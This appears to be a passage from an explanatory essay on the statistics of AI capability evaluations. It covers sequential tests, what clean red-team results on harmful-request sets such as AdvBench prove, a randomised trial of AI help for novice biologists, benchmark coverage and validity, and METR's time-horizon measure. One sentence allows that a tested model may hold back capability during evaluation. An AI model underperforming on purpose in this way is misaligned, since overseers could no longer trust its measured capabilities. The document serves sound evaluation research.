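In a sequential version of the evaluation, the evaluator checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they are clear enough. This version uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, such as 5% and 1%. With these rates, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by $0.99/0.95$, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies them by $0.01/0.05$, or 0.2. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the evaluator stops when the product of these factors reaches 19, which favours the lower rate, or falls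 to 1/19, which favours the higher one.

With no successes, the product reaches 19 after 72 trials. One success delays this to 112 trials, and two successes in the first two trials end the test in favour of the higher rate. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 110 trials on average, compared with 181 for the fixed test with similar error rates. This is close to the reduction of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for cases where the capability is absent. Evaluators must set the stopping rule in advance. If they kept testing until the results looked good, they would clear dangerous systems more than 5% of the time.

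Testing for several capabilities creates a similar problem. If ten capabilities are all at the 5% threshold, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, divides the allowed risk by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.5% risk of error and needs 104 clean trials instead of 59.

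### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. Some critics of safety testing go further and treat null results as nearly worthless. Kaur replies by calculating how much such a result should change someone's opinion. Kaur's examples come from red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. In these evaluations, a null or "clean" result means that no trial produced a harmful output.

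The calculation compares a higher rate of harmful outputs, $p$, with a lower one, $rp$. Kaur usually sets $r$ to 0.5, so the question is whether a safety measure has halved the rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with such requests 1% of the time, the probability of a clean result, in which it complies with none of the 520, is about 0.5%. If it complies 0.5% of the time, that probability is about 7.4%, roughly 14 times as high. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should therefore end at about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower one after a clean result. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. A clean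 result reaches that ceiling for evidence of safety, because no other result from 520 trials would be more reassuring.

Kaur measures evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. At these rates, no harmful outputs in 520 trials provides 3.8 bits and exactly one provides 2.8, a ratio of 1.4. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials.

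With 520 trials, a clean result outweighs a single harmful output only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range the harmful output outweighs the clean result, and above it a single harmful output no longer favours the higher rate. The table, calculated from Kaur's formulas, gives the factor by which each result multiplies the odds.

| Rates compared | No harmful output in 520 trials | One harmful output in 520 trials |
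|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 towards the lower rate | 1.2 towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |

For rare outputs, 520 clean trials are almost no evidence. The number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor is roughly inversely proportional to the rate. Doubling the odds in favor of half a given rate over the full rate takes 138 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, but 138,629 when it is 0.001%. If the evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, no clean result can shift the odds even twofold when the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

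That boundary depends on the budget, and the required number of trials would halve if the alternative were a rate of zero instead of half the higher rate. The boundary is also generous because it requires only a twofold shift in the odds, which is rarely enough. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

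A better test procedure can provide more evidence than a larger sample. Suppose a team of skilled testers would bring out a capability 90% of the time if it were dangerously high, and 10% of the time if it were acceptably low. Their whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts they try. If it fails, the odds shift ninefold towards the acceptable level, because failure is nine times as likely at that level (90% against 10%). At a rate of 0.1%, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a success to shift the odds as much. If the testers would succeed 85% of the time even at the acceptable level, one failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. For a failure to be strong evidence, the testers must therefore be likely to succeed at the dangerous level and much less likely to succeed at the acceptable one.

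Evaluators can estimate the 90% with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If their procedure usually brings the capability out of that model, its failure on a new model is evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such controls but almost never report how well the procedure works on them. The comparison assumes that the new model doesn't hold back more than the control does.

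Kaur still agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that a reproduced success can show that some procedure brings out a capability, while a null result from one procedure is very little evidence that none could. Like Redwood Research, Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse of current models when the evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous capabilities.

### A null result from 153 novices

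A randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory produced a null result that people can easily overstate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks.

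Four people in the AI group completed the set (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The four successes alone cannot show whether AI makes success more likely, because that requires a comparison with the other group. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

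Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio of the planned rates, 2.15, lies inside the interval, so the trial does not rule out the relative benefit it was designed to find. It does rule out the predicted level of success, because the Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 out of 77 runs from about 1% to 13%. That is well below both the planned 40.4% and the 27% that surveyed experts and experienced forecasters had predicted for the AI group.

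Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and their statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made beginners five times as likely to succeed at tasks like these, but it doesn't show that the models made no difference.

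The trial is weaker evidence about people who are better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models also often made mistakes that beginners could not recognise. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better on the one task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with newer models or better tools. The trial does not meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition for ruling out misuse, because the participants were not better than every attacker at getting help from a model.

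A larger trial could at least narrow the interval for beginners. If 6.6% of people complete the tasks without AI, researchers would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

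## How far results on tested tasks extend to untested ones

A larger trial would still measure only how AI affects beginners on the laboratory tasks the researchers chose, but anyone worried about misuse wants to know about laboratory work more widely. Coverage, which is how much of a task family the tested tasks represent, limits how far an evaluator can generalise from them to the whole family.

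The confidence intervals described earlier treat the tested tasks as a random sample from the family, but most test sets are not random samples. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would narrow the interval around the score but would not fix this problem. Most evaluations also have too few tasks that take people days.

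An evaluator who knows how much of a task family a test covers can calculate the range of possible overall success rates. Suppose the tested tasks represent 90% of what users ask for, and the model succeeds on 80% of them. It might fail at everything in the other 10% or succeed at all of it, so its overall success rate is between 72% and 82%. If the tested tasks represent only half of what users ask for, the range is 40% to 90%, and running more trials of those tasks doesn't narrow it.

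### Average performance over a task family

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a finite test can justify a claim about a whole task family. Let $T$ be the family, $f$ the model and $\mu_t(f)$ the model's average error on task $t$. They define a capability as a function $C_T(f)$ that depends only on how the model would respond across all of $T$. Two examples are the full list of average errors and the worst of them:

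$$C_T(f) = \{\mu_t(f)\}_{t\in T} \qquad\text{or}\qquad C_T(f) = \sup_{t\in T}\mu_t(f)$$

Neither definition mentions a test. An evaluation consists of a finite series of queries and a rule for estimating $C_T(f)$ from the results. The evaluator may choose queries based on earlier responses. The evaluation is good enough if, for every model it might be used on, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

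Suppose 20 companies use the same help-desk model, each for its own mix of questions. Wu and colleagues call each mix an environment. Estimating the success rate at one company to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 385 test questions. If the companies' questions have nothing in common, results from one reveal nothing about another, so the evaluator needs about 7,700. In general, the number of samples $n$ for $m$ unrelated environments is

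$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means that $n$ grows at least in proportion. An evaluator who cares only about the worst company saves nothing, because any of the 20 could be the worst.

Overlap between environments greatly reduces the number of test questions needed. Suppose each company's questions come evenly from half of one shared list of topics, with a different half for each company. If the evaluator draws test questions evenly from the whole list, about half of them will be relevant to any given company, so 770 questions are enough where 7,700 would otherwise be needed.

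For less tidy overlaps, the evaluator draws questions from a shared distribution $q$ and weights each score by $p_i(z)/q(z)$. This weight is how much more often question $z$ comes up in environment $i$ than in the test. The cost then depends on a quantity called the $\chi^2$-radius:

$$V = \inf_q \max_i \sum_z \frac{(p_i(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)} \qquad\qquad n = O\!\left(\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

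The sum is zero when environment $i$ matches the test distribution, and it grows as the two diverge. The evaluator picks $q$ to minimize the worst mismatch, and $O$ means that $n$ need not grow faster than the expression. When the environments are unrelated, $1+V$ equals $m$. In the example with shared topics, $1+V$ is at most 2, however many companies there are. The $\log m$ arises because the evaluation must be right about all the environments at once, and Wu and colleagues prove that no evaluation can avoid it in general.

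Their results assume that the evaluator knows every environment in advance. A company testing a model for its own help desk may come close to this, but a developer releasing a chatbot to the public can't list everything people will ask.

### Claims about every case

Some claims are about every case, not the average. Suppose a model adds two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999,999,999, and is always right except when the first number is between 4,000,000,000 and 4,000,999,999, where it is always wrong. It fails on one possible sum in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 random sums has a 90% chance of showing no errors. After such a test, the evaluator could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model gets at least 99.7% of random sums right, but would be wrong to conclude that it can add any two such numbers. A company with a revenue of 4,000,500,000 would get a wrong answer every time it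 entered that figure first.

About 30,000 random sums would probably reveal this fault. If the model failed only when the first number was exactly 4,000,000,000, a million random sums would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it.

Wu and colleagues prove that this problem is general for black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Let the inputs be $b$ bits long, so that there are $2^b$ of them, and let the evaluator make at most $Q$ queries. If

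$$Q\,(2M+1) \le \frac{2^b}{4}$$

then no procedure can count the errors to within $M$, with a success probability of at least 2/3, for every model it might face. The proof compares a flawless program with one that fails on a stretch of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs at a random position. The queries have at most a one in four chance of landing in the stretch. If they miss it, the evaluator sees the same correct answers from both programs and has to give the same estimate for both. But no number is within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$. By this reasoning, counting the errors in the $10^{20}$ sums to within ten billion can take more than 1.2 billion queries.

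Knowing that the program is short doesn't help much, because a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the faulty range. Wu and colleagues prove the result for small Boolean circuits, a mathematical model of simple programs. They expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved it.

An evaluator can get a guarantee about untested cases by knowing something that links them to the tested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if a fixed subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

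For addition, it would help to know that the model works column by column, as children learn to, and uses the same rule in every column. The evaluator would then need to check only 200 cases, the 100 possible pairs of digits with and without a carry. If the model handled all of them correctly, it would get every sum right, whatever the length. Test scores alone can't show that the model works this way, because the faulty model described above could also pass all 200 cases. The evaluator would have to examine the program or the inside of the network to find out.

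A good guess about where errors lie can improve a test. Many people would suspect that a model makes mistakes when a carry starts in the last column and runs through the other nine, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. Only about one random sum in two billion has such a carry, so an evaluator has to include these sums on purpose. Correct answers would be reassuring about long carries, but not about faults that nobody suspected.

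### Small changes to a task

Evaluators can measure how much results change between tasks that should be equivalent, most simply by rewording a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write several new versions of questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. They discarded versions that were too similar to the original or that failed automatic checks for a change of meaning. They ran 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with random sampling turned off.

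Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and an average of 37.4% across the different versions. Yet for 30% of the questions, the verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between at least two versions. The average hardly changed because gains on some questions nearly cancelled out losses on others.

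Some of this instability has causes other than wording, since answers can vary even at temperature zero. People who checked a sample of about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few of the new versions had probably changed the meaning. But these two problems are unlikely to explain disagreements on 30% of the questions.

The larger Qwen models were more consistent than the smaller ones, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, provides some evidence on newer models. Rewording a subset of 50 test cases changed Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one kind of error from 36% to 34%, a net change of one case, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, a net change of four. However, these are totals, which can hide changes in individual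 cases, and GPT-4.1's total on SimpleQA was also stable.

A test with one wording can still be good enough for comparing models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks and found that accuracy changed but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Finding out whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, however, requires asking it in several ways. Faghih and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one. These correspond to pass^k and pass@k, with wordings in place of repeated attempts.

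Skill at one task can also be a poor guide to skill at a similar one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on predicting one column of a table from the others, without any worked examples. For every model tested, how well it predicted other columns of a table was a poor guide to how well it predicted the column of interest. The experiment covered 31 columns of interest and 285 other columns. This comparison matters because an obvious way to forecast a model's performance is to test it on columns whose values the user already has.

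Changing the language of a task has more predictable effects, with some large exceptions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used models' scores on mathematics problems in some languages to predict their scores in another language. Across 768 combinations of model and language, the error was about 6 points. But Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the features of the language, and several large models did much worse than predicted in Estonian. The features of a language explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to one model in one language. The method is therefore good at predicting which languages are hard, but not which model will do unexpectedly badly in one of them.

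### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even if the tasks in a test represent all similar tasks, the test may not measure the ability it is named for. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" in a language model is similar. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it may not describe newer benchmarks.

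Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, criticises how developers use GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel objects that the test covers only three subjects and does not necessarily require reasoning. Claims that the model can reason at graduate level, help with school homework or write a research paper each need different evidence, and a multiple-choice test is especially weak evidence that it can write a paper.

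Reuel's criticism is based on the format and content of GPQA. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, audited 20 benchmarks by measuring what their questions demand. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people think. A language model rated 16,108 questions using the written descriptions of each level. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

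The designers of one audited benchmark, which consists of questions from a civil service examination, presented it as a test of logical reasoning. Its questions also required considerable ability on nearly all the other scales, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model with sound logic could therefore fail a question because it lacked the knowledge. The questions in three benchmarks for reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the scores would not show how far a model's ability extended.

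These faults are separate from scoring errors, such as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even if an evaluator corrected every answer in the civil service benchmark, the benchmark would still measure a mixture of abilities.

### Predicting scores from general ability

Defenders of broad tests can reply that a test's name matters little if its scores predict how a model will do on other tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences between models' scores. The first measures general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second measures whether a model is relatively better at coding and long documents or at competition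 mathematics and web search.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of 27 new models, predicting each one's scores using only data from older models and five of its own scores. They reported a median error of 4.83 points, which is too low because it includes the five known scores as predictions with no error.

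*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number per model predicted scores well overall, though models with unusual strengths were exceptions. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, jokingly named "Claudiness".

These results justify skipping some tests. Someone choosing between two models can often rely on their existing scores instead of running another established benchmark. But the method needs other models' scores on the same benchmark, so it can't predict how any model will do on a new kind of task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with at least eight scores. They also point out that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions before.

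The scores may also be correlated without a shared ability. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores rise together because both rise with age. Two unrelated skills will likewise be correlated across models if both improve with each new generation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the general ability found by such methods is often a proxy for model size.

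The sizes of most recent models are secret, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. Across 96 model configurations tested on 12 benchmarks, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points, so it still accounted for most of the shared variation. Some of the effect of date is real progress.

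Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks meant to represent economically useful work measure a separate economic ability. One of them, GDPval, consists of tasks from paid professional work. Using a standard statistical test, Zhu found no such ability. However, three factors predicted a model's score on a held-out economic benchmark slightly better than one factor did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. This advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. It also extended to the other eight benchmarks, so whatever a single score misses is not specific to economic tasks.

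All of these studies predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Users care more about whether these scores predict how useful a model will be at work. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to measure this.

Predicting success on individual questions is harder than predicting an average score. If a model averages 80%, the natural prediction for every question is 80%, which doesn't help anyone decide which questions to trust it with. Zhou and colleagues instead predicted success on each question from their ratings of its demands. They report the probability that their method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.84 on average across 15 models when it had learned from other questions of the same kinds. On tasks and entire benchmarks it had not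 seen, it scored 0.81 and 0.75, respectively.

The drop to 0.75 came mainly from reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think this happened mainly because their 20 benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands and contain too few questions that are hard for the best models. Models much stronger than o1 have come out since, so the shortage of hard questions has probably worsened.

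Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried predicting results from the text of each question instead of ratings of its demands. Their method predicted well when the new questions came from the same test as the ones it had learned from. On a different test, it could sometimes still predict which models would get a given question right, but its predictions of which questions a given model would get right were much closer to chance. These results overstate the method's typical accuracy, because they show the level that only the best-predicted 10% of questions or models reach. Shang and colleagues warn that such predictions are no substitute for testing a model directly on representative data.

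## Time horizons: a statistical measure examined in detail

METR reports its results on software tasks in terms of how long the tasks would take a skilled person, which is easier to understand than a score of 61% for someone who has not seen the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, it is about 12 hours. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to check most of the steps between the trials and that number.

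### From trials to a horizon

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long each person takes. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person (the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

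METR runs each model on every task several times, usually six or eight, and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The fitting procedure chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

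$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, so the curve must have a slope of about 0.81. With that slope, GPT-5's predicted success rate is 98% on a one-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

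Many of the tasks are variants of one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. To stop large families from dominating the fit, it divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the headline leaves out

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

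The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A manager who needs the work to be right four times in five can therefore give it jobs of about an hour, rather than a day and a half of work. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. This comparison is rough because METR changed both its tasks and its fitting method in between.

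The 80% horizon is also read from the fitted curve, not measured separately. As METR (2026) explains, the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the other half. METR found that GPT-5 falls somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. A system's runs at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were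 independent draws from a curve like METR's. So a model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, and task length is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail.

Some users need a success rate much higher than 80%. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

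### How uncertain the 12 hours are

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

METR calculates these intervals with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws task families at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve again to this sample, which gives a new time horizon. After many rounds, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons. Drawing whole families accounts for errors that cluster within a family.

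The interval is wide because the test has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. It includes 19 tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point, but it has few beyond it. If a random redraw includes only a few of the tasks that the model failed, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, so the interval can extend to 66 hours even though no task is longer than 30. The lower limit is closer to the estimate because the test has many shorter tasks on which to measure the model's success.

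This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from luck, but not from the shape of the curve or errors in the human times, so METR tried several other analyses. The shared-slope figure below is back-calculated from METR's noise-corrected one.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All runs at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
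| The same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these lie inside the interval, though the last one barely does. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But every change in the table lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than the interval alone implies.

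The second row looks paradoxical because it gives Opus 4.6 a better record than it actually had, yet the model's horizon falls by three hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit poorly. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon is shorter, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

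The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes comes mainly from a handful of tasks. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including five AI research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. On four of those five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in between none and half of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these. METR suspects instead that a few tasks have a lot of influence at this end of the range.

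Human times are also very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed times, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error, which gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is very rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

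METR also found a mistake in its own method. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised steep curves without justification. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Equal steps that are not equally hard

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, find that the first rise is much easier to achieve.

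They used item-response theory, a set of methods developed for examinations. Given a table of which students answered which questions correctly, it estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. Here the students are 26 AI systems and the questions are METR's 228 tasks. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian use, the chance $p$ that system $j$ succeeds at task $i$ follows

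$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability and $\theta_i$ the task's difficulty. A task that most systems fail gets a high difficulty, even if people finish it quickly.

They then asked how difficulty depends on human time. METR's method assumes a straight line, with every doubling of the human time adding the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The result is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one.

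A horizon inside the flat stretch is hard to interpret because a small gain in ability can move a model across most of that stretch. This mainly affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

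Nguyen and Fithian fitted the new curves to some of the task families and tested them on the rest. The new curves also predicted better than the best of METR's own methods on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be sure of.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be accurate about the systems' abilities but misleading in places when it expresses them in hours and minutes.

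Nobody knows how difficulty for AI rises on tasks that take humans more than 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a model could go from a week-long horizon to a month-long one with little improvement in ability. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty for AI in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos.

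### Why the trend is firmer than the points on it

METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without these simplifications. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

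The reason is simple arithmetic. Steady doubling means that the horizon $h$ of a model released at time $D$ follows

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{D}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the doubling time and $a$ sets the starting level. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the logarithms all shift by the same amount, which changes $a$ and leaves $\tau$ alone. Suppose three models released four months apart have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If the human times are all 2.3 times too long, the true horizons are 26, 52 and 104 minutes, which still double every four months.

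An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, and the published data can't rule this out. In the same example, suppose the one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but an ordinary professional would take 8 hours over the tasks that METR timed at 4. The horizon would then have risen from 1 hour to 8 in eight months, a doubling time of 2.7 months.

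A firm past trend also does not determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit that data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

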